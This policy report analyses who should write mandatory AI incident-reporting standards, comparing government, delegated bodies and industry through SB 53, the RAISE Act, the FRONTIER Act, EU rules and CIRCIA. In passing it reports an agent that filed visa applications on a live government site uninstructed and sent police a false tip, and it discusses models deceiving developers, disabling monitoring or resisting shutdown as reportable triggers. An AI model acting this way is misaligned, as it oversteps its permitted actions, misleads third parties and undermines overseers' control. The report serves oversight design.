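# Who Should Write Mandatory AI Incident-Reporting Standards: Government, Delegated Bodies or Industry

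## What an incident-reporting standard is and who can write one

An AI incident-reporting standard is the detailed text that sets out which events involving an AI system its developer should report, how soon, to whom and with what data. Aviation, medicine and electricity supply have had such standards for decades. Standards for frontier developers, the companies that train the most capable AI models, are new and differ between jurisdictions. In early December 2026, US federal officials were still working on theirs.

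Even well-designed safety policies cannot stop every serious harm, so governments want such reports to learn what goes wrong once models are in use. *The California Report on Frontier AI Policy* (Bommasani, Singer and colleagues, 2025) made this one of its eight principles for the state's governor. Existing regulators could act on some of what they learn without any new AI law. The reports also have to be comparable. CSET, a research centre at Georgetown University, reviewed older schemes in *An Argument for Hybrid AI Incident Reporting* and found that voluntary reporting in health care had missed incidents and produced records that analysts could not compare.

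### Incidents and near misses

An incident is an event in which an AI system causes harm or crosses a limit set for it. A rule may require the developer to report it. A near miss is an event that carried a foreseeable or imminent risk of an incident but did not become one.

The part of the first definition about harm is familiar, but the part about limits is newer. In October 2026, the US National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST), National Security Agency (NSA) and Cybersecurity and Infrastructure Security Agency (CISA) named this second kind of event a "control incident". The term appears in their voluntary practices for companies that train and test AI agents, which are systems that carry out tasks over many steps with little supervision. *The Incident Report Is Becoming a Building Block of AI Governance* (Hoefer, 2026) describes the agencies' definition as significant uninstructed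 action by an agent that compromises the policies, controls or security measures its operator put in place. An event can meet this definition without harming anyone outside the company. The AI system is the source of a control incident, whereas in an ordinary cyber incident a computer system or its data is the target. Hoefer gives the example of a model that Anthropic was testing on a practice government form, which instead filed visa applications on the live State Department site.

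The agencies exclude cases where an adversary directed the action, such as by planting instructions in material the model reads. They include near misses, at least as something companies can share with them. Hoefer supports this because investigators can learn from a series of near misses what repeatedly comes close to failing, while an accident shows them what failed once. He says companies hesitate to share such information mainly because a candid account of what broke, and of what engineers knew at the time, is as useful to a plaintiff or prosecutor as to a safety engineer.

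Any reporting standard also depends heavily on its trigger, the condition that makes an event reportable, and its reporting clock, the time allowed for a report and the moment from which that time runs. The starting moment can matter more than the number of days. Hoefer recounts that an Anthropic model sent Philadelphia police a false tip in July, and that the company detected it in late September and told the department in early October. Under a hypothetical 15-day limit, the company would probably have been on time if the clock started at detection, and several weeks late if it started at the event.

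### Statute, rule, technical standard, guidance

A sentence such as "report the theft of a model's weights within 72 hours" can appear in four kinds of text, and its effect on a company depends on which one it appears in.

A statute is a law that a legislature passes. Courts apply it, but only the legislature can rewrite it, which is slow. A government agency issues an agency rule using power that a statute gives it. In the United States, the agency normally publishes a proposal, takes public comment and then issues a final rule. The final rule binds companies much as a statute does, as long as the agency has stayed within its power.

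A technical standard is a specification, usually written by an expert committee at a body such as the International Organization for Standardization. It binds nobody until a law, a regulator or a contract requires compliance with it. Guidance is advice that an agency can issue in weeks and revise just as easily. A company does not break the law merely by ignoring it. The October practices from NIST, the NSA and CISA are guidance.

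In this report, "reporting standard" refers to the content: what triggers a report, when it is due, who receives it and what data it includes. Any of the four kinds of text can contain a reporting standard, but it is binding only if a law makes it so.

Real regimes usually combine these texts. In 2022, Congress set a 72-hour limit by statute for reporting cyberattacks on critical infrastructure, and left CISA to decide by rule which companies and attacks the duty covers. CSET sees a recent shift in American cybersecurity, in selected fields, from standards and other soft law towards mandates. That is some evidence that guidance alone did not produce the reports the government wanted, though companies may well be more or less willing to talk about misbehaving models than about cyberattacks.

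### Five roles

Arguments about who should "run" incident reporting tend to merge five jobs:

- The drafter writes the standard.
- The approver puts it into force or sends it back.
- The recipient takes in the reports and looks after them.
- The investigator works out why an event happened.
- The enforcer penalises companies that report late, badly or not at all.

One organisation can do several of these jobs, but a government might not want it to do all of them, because people tell more to an organisation that cannot punish them. The United States divides the jobs in civil aviation. The National Transportation Safety Board writes the rule on which accidents and incidents an aircraft operator must notify, receives the notices and investigates. It cannot penalise an airline, because that power belongs to the Federal Aviation Administration. Pilots and controllers can report near misses confidentially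 to NASA, which removes identifying details before it shares what it has learned.

CSET wants something similar for AI, with reports going to an independent outside body and a separate board investigating the significant cases. In October, Scott Kupor, who directs the federal personnel office and helps lead the White House's AI task force, suggested another way to divide the work. Independent auditors could report their findings to company boards while the government kept the power to verify and enforce compliance, according to MeriTalk's *White House AI Task Force Weighs Safety, US Competitiveness*.

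The usual objection to letting companies write the rules is that they would be judging their own conduct. This objection is strongest where the companies also approve and enforce the rules, and weaker where a government agency does both. It still applies there, because the companies can define reportable incidents so narrowly that some events go unreported, and the agency cannot punish them for not reporting events the standard doesn't cover.

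### Three candidate drafters

Legislatures and agencies could write the standard. They can bind companies and they answer to voters directly or indirectly, but they see little of what happens inside a developer's test environment. Industry could also write it. Companies see what happens in those environments first and in most detail, but they have commercial and legal reasons to report less of it. The third option is a delegated body, a non-government organisation that a law authorises to draft binding rules under government supervision. The government first certifies that the organisation is fit for the job, then approves each rule or remands it (returns it to the drafters).

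Few regimes rely on government, delegated bodies or industry alone. In the European Union, the legislature used the AI Act to require developers of the riskiest general-purpose models to report serious incidents "without undue delay". Independent experts, who consulted companies among others, then drafted a code of practice that turned this phrase into deadlines of two to fifteen days, depending on the harm.

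Industry writes part of the American arrangement. In late September 2026, leading AI companies signed a voluntary White House accord on internal controls and outside auditors. CNA's *US administration officials met with signers of AI accord on Thursday* (2026) reports that the signatories have since committed to having minimum internal standards for those controls in place by 31 January 2027. A federal official is designing the process for reporting to the government. An agent commits a control incident only by compromising limits that its operator set, so the company that writes those limits partly determines what triggers a report, and a company that sets few limits may have few control incidents to report.

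The model for the delegated body is the North American Electric Reliability Corporation, which sets reliability standards for the American electricity grid. Congress authorised the arrangement in 2005, and the Federal Energy Regulatory Commission certified the corporation the following year. Drafting teams of mostly industry specialists write the standards, including one on reporting events, and the Commission approves them or sends them back.

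### Why the question is pressing in December 2026

President Trump announced the Super Intelligence Force on 4 October 2026 ("super intelligence" is his administration's term for AI). Its mandate, according to Hindustan Times' *After White House accord, Trump announces formation of Super Intelligence Force*, is to coordinate both the federal effort to keep America's lead in AI and the government's dealings with AI companies, infrastructure providers and the public. Jay Clayton, the Director of National Intelligence, heads it. The other leaders are Kupor; Andrew Ferguson, who chairs the Federal Trade Commission; and Emil Michael, the Under Secretary of War for Research and Engineering.

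Five days later, after Anthropic had told the government about the visa applications and other episodes, the Force issued a statement, first reported by Curi, Caputo and Fried (2026) in *Anthropic breaches spark White House AI reporting mandate*. The Force said that developers had a national-security duty to disclose incidents at once and repair the harm. Its leaders warned that late notification and inadequate corrective action "will not be tolerated" (quoted in Stan, 2026, *Super Intelligence Force starts work with a 120-day clock*).

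RMF24's *Incydent z AI. Model wysyłał fałszywe wnioski wizowe i zgłosił fikcyjne zabójstwo* points out that the statement named no penalty for late reporting. UA.News' *US requires AI companies to report incidents* reports that the first accounts of the statement mentioned no means of checking compliance. A White House statement is neither a statute nor an agency rule, so any legal force it has must come from existing law. Clayton seemed to treat the matter as open. According to MeriTalk (2026), on 17 October, eight days after the statement, he was still describing the visa applications as a reason the Force was considering mandatory reporting.

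The Force held its first official meeting on 15 October and gave Michael the job of designing the reporting process. It did not discuss new laws or rules. NDTV's *Trump's AI Task Force To Commission Report On Technology's Risks* reports that the White House wants the process to provide early warnings and regular notifications of "breaches, hacks, jailbreaks, and other issues". A jailbreak is a user's trick for getting a model past its safeguards. NIST, the NSA and CISA exclude such adversary-directed events from their definition of a control incident, so within two days the federal government had two different lists of what it wanted reported.

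Michael's process does not seem to have been published yet. On 12 November he spoke to the Force about progress on national standards for reporting safety incidents, according to CNA's *Trump's AI task force met Thursday, discussed AI-powered cyberattacks*. When officials met the accord's signatories on 3 December, the White House announced dates for auditors, board committees and internal controls, but CNA's summary mentions no reporting process. The process could be published at any time, so this point is worth rechecking before relying on it.

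Matched to the five roles, the federal arrangement in public accounts up to early December looks like this:

| Role | Who holds it |
|---|---|
| Drafter | Michael, for the reporting process; NIST, the NSA and CISA, for the voluntary practices |
| Approver | Nobody named; the Force's recommendations go to the President |
| Recipient | NIST, the NSA and CISA for voluntary reports; "the government" for the rest |
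| Investigator | Developers, who are to analyse root causes themselves under the voluntary practices |
| Enforcer | The Justice Department, the Federal Trade Commission and others, under existing law |

Enforcement involves the most officials but perhaps has the weakest legal basis. The Justice Department announced its own task force on 5 November to organise criminal and civil cases involving AI and to act as the main point of contact with the Super Intelligence Force, according to the law firm Bracewell's *The Implications Of DOJ’s New Super Intelligence Task Force* (2026). Kupor has said that the standards for developers will rest on existing criminal and civil laws. The News International's *Scott Kupor reveals how the ‘Super Intelligence’ task force will push AI* reports that legal experts doubt how well that will work, because product-liability and anti-hacking laws were not written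 with AI models in mind.

The Force has 120 days to send the President its recommendations. MeriTalk counts from the Force's creation on 4 October, which makes the deadline 1 February 2027. Stan counts from the adoption of the charter on 15 October, as does Gold (2026) in *White House’s AI task force gets to work*, which makes it 12 February. Either way, the companies' own control standards are due first. A new Congress with Democratic majorities in both houses will also have taken its seats by then. Lau, Frame and colleagues (2026), in *November 2026 US Tech Policy Roundup*, report that one House Democrat is already reworking a bill, the FRONTIER Act, to widen incident reporting. The government, the industry and Congress may therefore all be writing parts of the same standard this winter before anyone has decided who should write which parts.

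Whoever makes that decision has to begin by separating the policy choices in drafting, such as how much harm is too much to keep private, from the technical ones, such as which log entries prove that harm. Comparing the candidates is useful only after that. They are legislatures and agencies, industry, and a certified body, including the proposals to create one for frontier AI. The next option to consider is a law that gives legal effect to technical standards and codes, which lets the government use outside drafters without certifying them. The last step is to test whether delegation could work in practice. It requires failure categories that stay stable long enough to write rules around, data that the drafters can see, lawful powers, independence from the companies, and a way for the government to take the job back.

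## Dividing the drafting job into policy and technical decisions

Anyone who drafts a reporting standard has to make at least eight decisions. Four of them settle its trigger, clock, data fields and recipient. The other four are:

- Coverage: which companies and AI systems the duty applies to.
- Severity threshold: how bad the event has to be.
- Confidentiality and use: who else may see the report, and whether anyone may use it against the company or person who made it.
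- Penalties: what happens to a company that reports late, falsely or not at all.

Laws often settle only a few of these decisions. *Mapping General-Purpose AI Governance in Twenty AI Middle-Power Jurisdictions* (2026) has 105 records on serious-incident reporting. Of these, 78 are confirmed absences of a rule, and 27 are provisions that require or recommend reporting. Most of the 27 name a body to report to but leave the trigger, the time allowed or both undefined. A legislature that leaves the trigger undefined in effect lets industry choose it, perhaps unintentionally, because a company usually has to decide whether an event is worth reporting before anyone outside has heard of it.

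### Four questions to ask of each decision

A decision that weighs one group's interests against another's is a policy decision. For example, a lower severity threshold gives the public more information but requires more staff time from companies and exposes them to more legal risk. Voters can remove the legislators who make that trade-off, but not a standards committee. *Administrative Law's Fourth Settlement* (2026) similarly argues that when governments use AI systems to reach decisions, trade-offs between values need a democratic legitimacy that a technical system cannot supply. The argument also applies to a committee of engineers, but less strongly, because a legislature can question the engineers.

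One test is whether a decision needs knowledge that only developers hold. An official can decide that the government should hear about agents that switch off their own monitoring, but it is much harder for someone outside the company to know which internal logs would reveal this.

The drafting job can be divided partly by how fast each part goes out of date. *Open Problems in AI Incident Governance* (Sidhu, Scholefield and colleagues, 2026) points out that a classification based on AI techniques and written before the transformer, the design behind today's language models, would now put most incidents under "other". A legislature cannot keep amending a statute to prevent that, but a scale of fines can last for decades.

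One sign that a decision is about policy is that it imposes a burden backed by punishment. If the state can fine a company for breaking a rule, someone with public authority should have decided that breaking it justifies a fine.

A decision that trades off interests or exposes companies to punishment should stay with officials, meaning legislators and the agencies that answer to them. A decision that depends on developers' knowledge or ages quickly is a candidate for outside drafters, whether from industry or a delegated body. Where a decision does both, the government can split it. The answers in this table are rough judgements:

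| Decision | Weighs interests? | Needs developers' knowledge? | Goes out of date | Burden backed by punishment? | Who should make it |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Coverage | Yes | A little | Within years | Yes | Officials |
| Trigger | Yes | Yes | Within months | Yes | Officials name the kinds of event; outside drafters describe how to recognise them |
| Severity threshold | Yes | Some | Within years | Yes | Officials set the level; outside drafters work out how to measure it |
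| Clock | Yes | Some | Slowly | Yes | Officials set the starting moment and the limit; outside drafters plan follow-up reports |
| Data fields | A little | Yes | Within months | A little | Outside drafters |
| Recipient | Yes | No | Slowly | No | Officials |
| Confidentiality and use | Yes | A little | Slowly | Yes, if reports can become evidence | Officials |
| Penalties | Yes | No | Slowly | Yes | Officials |

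The data fields are the only part that goes almost entirely to outside drafters. The trigger, the threshold and the reporting deadline each need to be split into policy and technical decisions, and most of the difficulty is in deciding where to split them.

Agencies can make some policy decisions instead of the legislature. Coverage often depends on a threshold for company size or computing power that becomes outdated within years, so a legislature might state the aim and let an agency adjust the threshold. Protecting reports from use in court, however, normally requires a statute.

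Ortega (2025), in *AIs' threat to national security can be countered through an incident regime*, divides the reporting trigger differently. Before releasing a frontier model, its developer would write a "national security case", a structured argument that the model does not pose an unacceptable threat. One claim might be that the model cannot help a technically able person with no cybersecurity training to find and exploit software flaws. Any event that weakens a claim in the case would count as an incident, and the developer would have to notify a government agency within 24 hours of discovering it.

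This keeps the trigger up to date, because the developer writes a new case for each model. It also lets the developer choose how specific its claims are, and a vague claim is hard to weaken. Ortega leaves open which threats the case should cover. That choice requires weighing interests and creates a duty, so by the test above, officials should make it.

### What nine older industries suggest about the drafter

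In *Designing Incident Reporting Systems for Harms from General-Purpose AI*, Wei and Heim (2026) examine incident reporting in nine American industries: nuclear power, aviation, pesticides, pharmaceuticals, cybersecurity, dams, rail, workplace safety and healthcare. They describe any reporting system along seven dimensions. They do not ask who should write the rules, so the last column adds what each dimension implies for that question.

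| Dimension | Options | Implication for the drafter |
|---|---|---|
| Policy goal | Learning from incidents, or accountability for harm | Officials should choose before drafting starts |
| Who submits and receives reports | Users, victims, outsiders, companies, employees, governments | Officials, because the choice creates duties and powers |
| Type of incident | Safety, rights or security | Officials choose the types; specialists in each describe them |
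| How far the risk has developed | Hazard, situation, near miss or harm | Officials decide whether near misses count; developers know what one looks like |
| Enforcement | Voluntary or mandatory | The legislature, since only law can compel a report |
| Anonymity | Open, confidential or anonymous | Officials, because a promise of secrecy needs legal backing |
| Action after a report | Sharing, public disclosure, audit or regulatory action | Officials for audits and sanctions; outside drafters can design formats for sharing |

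The policy goal affects nearly every other drafting decision. Wei and Heim found few systems that pursue both learning and accountability, because the two tend to need opposite designs. People who expect a fine are unlikely to volunteer their mistakes. If officials don't tell the drafting committee which goal to pursue, the committee will end up choosing one itself, for instance when it decides how much a reporter must admit about an incident's cause.

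Government drafters have conflicts of interest too. Wei and Heim note that a regulator may avoid asking for reports that would make its own work look bad. Regulators still run most mandatory reporting by companies, while bodies without regulatory power mostly run schemes for learning. Agencies also tend to write separate rules for the same event. In the longer version of their paper, Wei and Heim (2025) cite a count of at least 45 federal cyber-incident reporting requirements, some of them duplicates, across 22 agencies. An outside drafter could write a common form but could not make the agencies accept it.

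The evidence supports leaving decisions about confidentiality to officials while giving industry a say. In a survey of healthcare providers that Wei and Heim cite, 72% of physicians said they would be more likely to report incidents if the law protected the reports from discovery in court. No technical committee can grant that protection. But protection may not be enough to persuade companies to take part. When the Federal Railroad Administration copied NASA's confidential scheme for aviation, only 23 of about 800 American railroads joined. One reason the aviation scheme did better, according to Wei and Heim, is that the Federal Aviation Administration involved the industry early in designing it.

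These cases are all American. Wei and Heim did not weigh the costs of reporting against its benefits, and their framework leaves out operational details, such as the contents of a report.

### What goes into a report

The most detailed list of contents comes from CSET. Dixon and Frase (2025), in *AI Incidents*, compiled it from AI incident databases, frameworks for classifying harm, and reporting systems in transport, healthcare and cybersecurity. A mandatory report, on their list, has nine components:

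- the type of event (incident or near miss)
- the type of harm
- the mechanism of harm
- severity factors
- technical information
- context and circumstances
- the people and organisations involved
- the response
- the ethical impact.

Several of these suit a drafter who knows the technology. The mechanism of harm covers technical causes, such as a system vulnerability or corrupted training data, and human ones, such as misuse. The technical information consists of documents describing the model, the system around it and the training data. Public databases hold little of this information because they rely mostly on news reports. Context, people involved and response are mostly factual fields that any competent drafter could write.

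Even simple fields on a reporting form need careful drafting. The European Commission's template has a field for an incident's "end date", which Sidhu and colleagues point out could mean the day the company fixed the system or the day the harm stopped. They also doubt that companies can say at the outset how many users an incident harmed or how far the harm can be undone. They suggest making such fields optional or leaving them for follow-up reports. Someone who has investigated incidents is more likely than a legislator to foresee these problems.

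Other components of a reporting form are policy decisions. Dixon and Frase list "near miss" as a type of event, which extends the reporting duty to events that harmed nobody. They argue that such events reveal new risks early and show what prevented the harm. Their seven types of harm, taken from the OECD, include psychological and reputational harm, and a government that leaves those out has decided that they matter less. Deciding which affected groups to ask about is also a policy choice. Sidhu and colleagues found that the Commission's template concentrates on users, while the OECD's framework also covers groups such as children, trade unions and businesses, so a bystander injured by an AI system would be easier to record on the OECD's form.

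Severity is the component that Dixon and Frase leave unfinished. They name seven factors:

- whether anyone can remedy the harm
- how acute it was
- whether it fell disproportionately on some people
- how many people it reached
- how long it lasted
- how often it recurred
- whether those affected could contest or opt out of the system's output.

They do not combine the seven factors into a rating, and they note that people and governments judge severity differently depending on social and legal context. So experts can collect information on all seven factors and still disagree about whether an incident was serious enough to report.

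### A hard case: the severity threshold

Choosing a numerical threshold for reporting is a policy decision, because it depends on how much harm a government is willing to leave unreported. SB 53, California's 2025 law on frontier AI, defines a catastrophic risk as one that could kill or seriously injure more than 50 people or cause more than $1 billion in property damage, and developers must report harm that results from such a risk. Two of the law's four reporting triggers rely on this definition, while the other two require a death or bodily injury but set no minimum number. New York legislators first chose 100 deaths or serious injuries for their own law, according to Sidhu and colleagues, before adopting California's definition. No measurement could have shown them which number was right.

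A high reporting threshold can exclude a great many incidents. *Stress-testing AI incident escalation* (Gomez, Harré and colleagues, 2026) gives the example of a cyber breach that affects 10,000 users and causes documented psychological harm, yet meets neither of California's numerical thresholds. In one hospital study that Wei and Heim cite, fewer than 1% of reported safety incidents caused major harm, so a threshold at that level would have excluded more than 99% of the reports. If a threshold is too low, however, the recipient gets more reports than it can read.

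How incidents are counted matters as much as the numerical threshold for reporting them. Gomez and colleagues put ten real and adapted incidents through an eight-step test for deciding which ones needed an international response. The test worked well for sudden, severe events in which the AI system's role was clear. It worked less well for the sexual deepfakes that users made with Grok, xAI's chatbot, at a peak of about 6,700 images an hour. A single image might score two or three on the five-point severity scale, which is below the level for escalation. The case qualified only because assessors could group incidents with a common cause. Even then, the deepfakes scored three in several categories of harm but four in none, and the scale had no way to combine scores across categories. A drafter could present a rule to count each image separately as a technical convention, but that rule would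 keep the whole episode out of the reports.

Something similar has happened with data breaches. Some American states exempted encrypted data from their notification laws, presumably because a thief cannot read it. Companies then left breaches unreported even when the thief had also taken the encryption key. Consumer complaints about data breaches fell by 13.1% in states that closed this loophole, according to research that Wei and Heim cite.

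Leaving out numbers causes problems too. The EU's AI Act refers to "serious harm to a person's health", and Gomez and colleagues object that this gives developers no measurable level of seriousness to test for. Vague wording also gives companies room to argue. When American road-safety rules were unclear about which defect documents carmakers had to hand over, manufacturers denied that the defects existed or that they affected safety. One later issued a recall for the faults it had disputed.

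Gomez and colleagues prefer the approach of the EU's rules on digital resilience in finance, which set modest reporting thresholds on several measures, including more than 100,000 affected clients, more than 24 hours of disruption and more than €100,000 in losses. Firms must also add together incidents that share a root cause. For ongoing harms, such as the psychological effects of chatbots on a small share of a very large number of users, Gomez and colleagues suggest reporting an abnormal rise in the rate of harm. Officials would still have to choose the thresholds, decide whether related incidents count together, and say how large a rise is tolerable. Outside drafters could then work out how to identify a shared cause and measure the rate.

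### Whether the two kinds of decision can be separated

Critics can reply that the deepfake example defeats this division, because if a counting convention can determine what the public learns, there may be no purely technical decisions to delegate. *From TCP/IP to MCP* (2026), a comparison of internet protocols with newer ones for AI agents, cites the scholar DeNardis for the general point that when technical standards settle matters of public interest, it matters who sets them and how. The body that writes many of the internet's standards consists of a few thousand unrepresentative people, and billions rely on their work. *Administrative Law's Fourth Settlement* warns of "values laundering", in which an AI system's apparent neutrality hides a choice between values. A committee's technical vocabulary could also hide such a choice.

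A government can delegate drafting even though, as critics rightly say, no clear line separates policy decisions from technical ones. It can set the standard's purpose and minimum requirements, then leave the measurement to others. Dixon and Frase propose something close to this in their "federated" framework, where a central authority sets minimum requirements and other agencies or non-government organisations adapt them. A legislature could, for example, require a report whenever an AI system seriously injures someone, whether in one event or in a series of related ones. The drafters would decide what evidence shows that events are related. Their values would still affect the result, but they could not lawfully exclude series of events altogether.

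This only works if the approver notices when a measurement rule undercuts the minimum, and an agency with few technical staff may not. The government could therefore require drafters to test each draft on a set of past incidents, much as Gomez and colleagues did with their own test, and to publish a list of the incidents it would leave unreported. An official can judge whether that list is acceptable without being able to check the measurements behind it.

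## Rules written by legislatures and agencies

When government writes the rules itself, the legislature can define the reportable events in the statute or direct an agency to define them. California and New York put the definitions in the statute, while some bills in Congress lean toward the first approach and others toward the second. Agencies have a longer record of writing reporting rules for cyberattacks and car crashes than for AI, so those rules are the best evidence of how quickly and how well agencies do this work.

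### Two states that wrote the definitions themselves

The California Legislature's *Senate Bill No. 53* (2025), usually called SB 53, took effect in January 2026. It lists four kinds of critical safety incident:

- Someone gains unauthorised access to a frontier model's weights (the numbers that training produces and that determine the model's outputs), alters them or copies them out, and death or bodily injury results.
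- A catastrophic risk materialises and causes harm.
- Loss of control of a model causes death or bodily injury.
- A model deceives its developer in order to get round controls or monitoring, outside a test designed to provoke this, and in a way that shows a materially higher catastrophic risk.

The developer has 15 days from discovering an incident to report it to the state's Office of Emergency Services. If the incident poses an imminent risk of death or serious physical injury, the developer has 24 hours to tell an appropriate authority, such as the police. The report is short and gives the date, the reasons the event qualifies, a plain description, and whether the developer's internal use of the model was involved. Members of the public can file reports too.

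New York copied these triggers and data fields almost word for word into the New York State Senate's *Responsible AI Safety and Education (RAISE) Act*. Governor Kathy Hochul signed a first version in December 2025 and the final one on 27 March 2026, according to Mondaq's *New York Finalizes RAISE Act For Frontier AI Models* (2026). The law takes effect on 1 January 2027. Reports will go to DIGIT, a new office in the state's Department of Financial Services.

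The main difference between the New York and California laws is when the reporting period starts. A New York developer has 72 hours from when it determines that an incident has occurred, or learns enough to reasonably believe that one has. California counts from "discovering" the incident, a word the act does not define. A company in California could argue that it had discovered nothing until its investigation finished, which would be much harder to argue under New York's wording.

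Both laws require every frontier developer to report incidents, but their penalty clauses cover only large frontier developers, those with annual revenue above $500 million. A frontier developer is anyone who has trained or begun training a model with more than 10²⁶ computing operations. This gap in the penalties may matter little while training at this scale costs so much, but it may matter more as the cost falls.

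The bigger weakness is the requirement of death or bodily injury. If a thief copied the complete weights of a leading model, but nobody was hurt and no catastrophe followed, the developer would not have to report it in either state. The California Legislature seems to have taken a wider view in the same act's whistleblower protections, where "critical safety incident" includes weight theft that results in damage to or loss of property, including intangible property. The difference may be deliberate, since the two parts serve different purposes, but it gives the act's central term two meanings.

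Because of the injury requirement, the episodes that prompted the White House to demand immediate disclosure would not have been reportable under California's definition, or under New York's had it been in force. According to Hoefer, the Anthropic model that strayed onto the live State Department site filed 20 incomplete visa applications there in May and August 2026, and the department processed none of them. Nobody died or was injured, no catastrophic risk materialised, and nothing in Hoefer's account suggests that the model was deceiving Anthropic. The false tip to the Philadelphia police would not have met either state's definition for the same reasons.

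Only the fourth trigger requires no injury. A model caught deceiving its developer counts as an incident even if the developer stops it in time. This is the closest either law comes to covering near misses, and it covers only one kind.

### How the two states can change their definitions

From January 2027, California's Department of Technology must review the definitions of "frontier model", "frontier developer" and "large frontier developer" every year and recommend changes to the Legislature. These definitions determine who the rules cover. California has no schedule for reviewing the definition of "critical safety incident", which determines what triggers a report, although that definition is likely to go out of date sooner.

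New York did better here. Starting in 2028, its office must publish a yearly report that includes any recommended updates to the act as a whole. IRMI's *The New York Responsible Artificial Intelligence Safety and Education (RAISE)* notes that the office can also adopt rules to implement the act. The office could presumably use a rule to explain what counts as loss of control, but it could not use one to delete the words "causing death or bodily injury".

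California and New York have one way to change what companies do without new legislation. In both states, the office that receives reports can designate a federal law, regulation or guidance document whose reporting requirements are substantially equivalent to the state's or stricter. A developer may then declare that it will follow the federal document instead, after which failing to meet that document breaks state law. Federal guidance that isn't otherwise binding could therefore become binding under state law on the companies that opted for it. New York also requires these developers to send the state copies of their federal reports, while California does not.

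### What the bills in Congress leave to agencies

The U.S. House of Representatives' *FRONTIER Act* (2026), H.R. 9925, covers the same four categories of incident as the state laws but drops the injury requirement from two of them, so any unauthorised access to a frontier model's weights and any loss of control would be reportable. Developers would have 72 hours from when they reasonably believe an incident has occurred to report it to a new Under Secretary of Commerce for AI Security, and 24 hours to tell law enforcement about an imminent risk to life. The maximum penalty would be $1 million per violation, with each day counted as a separate violation. Unlike the state fines, this penalty would apply to every frontier developer.

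Without an injury requirement, whether an incident must be reported depends heavily on the phrase "loss of control", which the bill does not define. Anthropic's visa applications might or might not qualify, because nobody had asked the model to file them, but Anthropic could presumably have shut it down at any moment. In California this ambiguity rarely matters, because the injury requirement excludes most doubtful cases. Under the FRONTIER Act a company would have to resolve it within 72 hours, at a possible cost of $1 million a day.

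An agency rule would be the obvious way to resolve this, but the bill gives the Under Secretary no clear authority to write one. Its sponsors describe the rulemaking power as "narrow" in the Office of Rep. Trahan's *Section-by-Section Summary*. The Under Secretary would have to write rules on three subjects within 180 days: minimum requirements for companies' safety frameworks, the licensing of independent verification organisations, and the tests for when a changed model or framework needs fresh scrutiny. The Under Secretary could also set the format of incident reports and require extra information in them. None of these powers covers the definition of an incident. Congress would decide what counts as a reportable incident and leave the details of the reports to the agency. This is close to the division that the previous section favoured, except that no one is assigned to describe how to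 recognise a loss of control.

The Under Secretary must review the computing, revenue and spending thresholds for coverage at least every two years, taking account of more efficient algorithms and hardware, but may only raise them. Better algorithms are a reason to lower the computing threshold, because they let a developer build an equally capable model with less computing. If dangerous models become cheap to train, the agency would have to ask Congress to amend the law before it could lower the thresholds.

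The AI Incident Reporting Act would leave more decisions to the agency. Representative Nathaniel Moran introduced the bill on 25 June 2026, according to PYMNTS's *House Bill Would Require Frontier AI Developers to Report Dangerous Activity* (2026). According to the sponsor's description, reprinted in Gladewater Mirror's *Moran introduces AI Incident Reporting Act to keep tabs on artificial intelligence*, Congress would list the kinds of incident, and the Commerce Department would decide which models are capable enough to be covered. Commerce would also set the reporting thresholds after consulting developers, academics, cybersecurity experts and national-security officials. Developers would have seven days from discovery to file a report and could add details later. Commerce would have 48 hours to notify congressional leaders of the most serious reports.

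Moran's list includes attempts by a model to evade oversight or resist shutdown, and unauthorised access to weights or their theft. It also includes things that are not events, such as evidence that a model can by itself speed up the development of more powerful AI, which a company could discover in a routine test where nothing went wrong. This gives the government earlier warning than a list of accidents would, but it makes incident reporting overlap with the reporting of test results. Commerce would have to say how strong the evidence must be before the seven days start.

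Senator Maria Cantwell, the senior Democrat on the Senate Commerce Committee, has proposed a framework on "catastrophic" AI risks that would have government technologists at NIST develop standards, according to Law360's *House, Senate Dems Pitch Plans To Clamp Down On AI Harms*. NIST is not a regulator, so a statute or another agency would have to make its standards compulsory.

The state laws and the two House bills compare as follows:

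| | SB 53 | RAISE Act | FRONTIER Act | Moran's bill |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Status | In force since January 2026 | Applies from January 2027 | Introduced July 2026 | Introduced June 2026 |
| Who defines the trigger | Legislature | Legislature, with implementing rules from DIGIT | Congress | Congress lists incidents; Commerce sets thresholds |
| Does weight theft have to injure someone? | Yes | Yes | No | No such condition in the sponsor's description |
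| Clock | 15 days from discovery | 72 hours from determination or reasonable belief | 72 hours from reasonable belief | Seven days from discovery |
| Recipient | Office of Emergency Services | DIGIT | Under Secretary of Commerce for AI Security | Secretary of Commerce |

If the FRONTIER Act passed, state reporting rules might lose most of their importance. The bill would bar states from imposing new substantive incident-reporting obligations for frontier AI, and its sponsors name SB 53, the RAISE Act and an Illinois law as the kind of statute they have in mind.

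### Europe and Australia

The European Union's legislature defined "serious incident" in the AI Act and told the Commission to explain the definition. Article 73 requires providers of high-risk AI systems, such as those that screen job applicants or form part of a medical device, to report serious incidents to the market-surveillance authority of the country where the incident happened. Providers have 15 days from becoming aware of an incident, 10 days if someone has died, and 2 days for a widespread infringement or a serious disruption of critical infrastructure. Developers of the riskiest general-purpose models have a separate reporting duty.

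The Act also required the Commission to publish guidance on the article by 2 August 2025. The Commission missed that deadline, published a draft on 26 September 2025 and took comments until 7 November. The draft is useful largely because it clarifies terms that the legislature left general. For example, the Act covers harm that a system causes "directly or indirectly". Under the draft, this includes harm that results when a person acts on a system's wrong output, such as when a doctor trusts a faulty reading of a scan. But guidance cannot change the Act's definition, and European courts can interpret it differently.

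The Omnibus, a 2026 law amending the AI Act, gave companies more time to prepare by postponing the requirements for high-risk systems. The National Law Review's *EU Digital Omnibus on AI Enters Into Force* (2026) gives the new dates as 2 December 2027 and 2 August 2028, depending on the type of system. Article 73 will have little practical effect before then. Anyone applying it should check whether a final text has replaced the draft guidance.

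In November 2026, Australia committed to consider making notification of AI incidents mandatory. That commitment leaves open who would write the rules.

### Four and a half years of CIRCIA

The Cyber Incident Reporting for Critical Infrastructure Act, or CIRCIA, is the clearest American test of telling an agency to write the rules. Besides the 72-hour limit for reporting cyberattacks, Congress set one of 24 hours for ransom payments, and it left the question of coverage to CISA. No company has to comply until CISA's final rule takes effect, which has taken far longer than Congress planned:

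- **March 2022:** The President signs CIRCIA. CISA has two years to propose a rule and a further 18 months to finish it.
- **April 2024:** CISA publishes its proposal, a few weeks late.
- **October 2025:** CISA misses the legal deadline for the final rule.
- **February 2026:** CISA announces public meetings for March and April to hear more objections. A lapse in its department's funding postpones them.
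- **May 2026:** CISA misses its own revised target.
- **June 2026:** More than 1,200 people take part in the rescheduled meetings.
- **September 2026:** CISA misses another target.
- **1 October 2026:** CISA sends the final rule to the White House for review.

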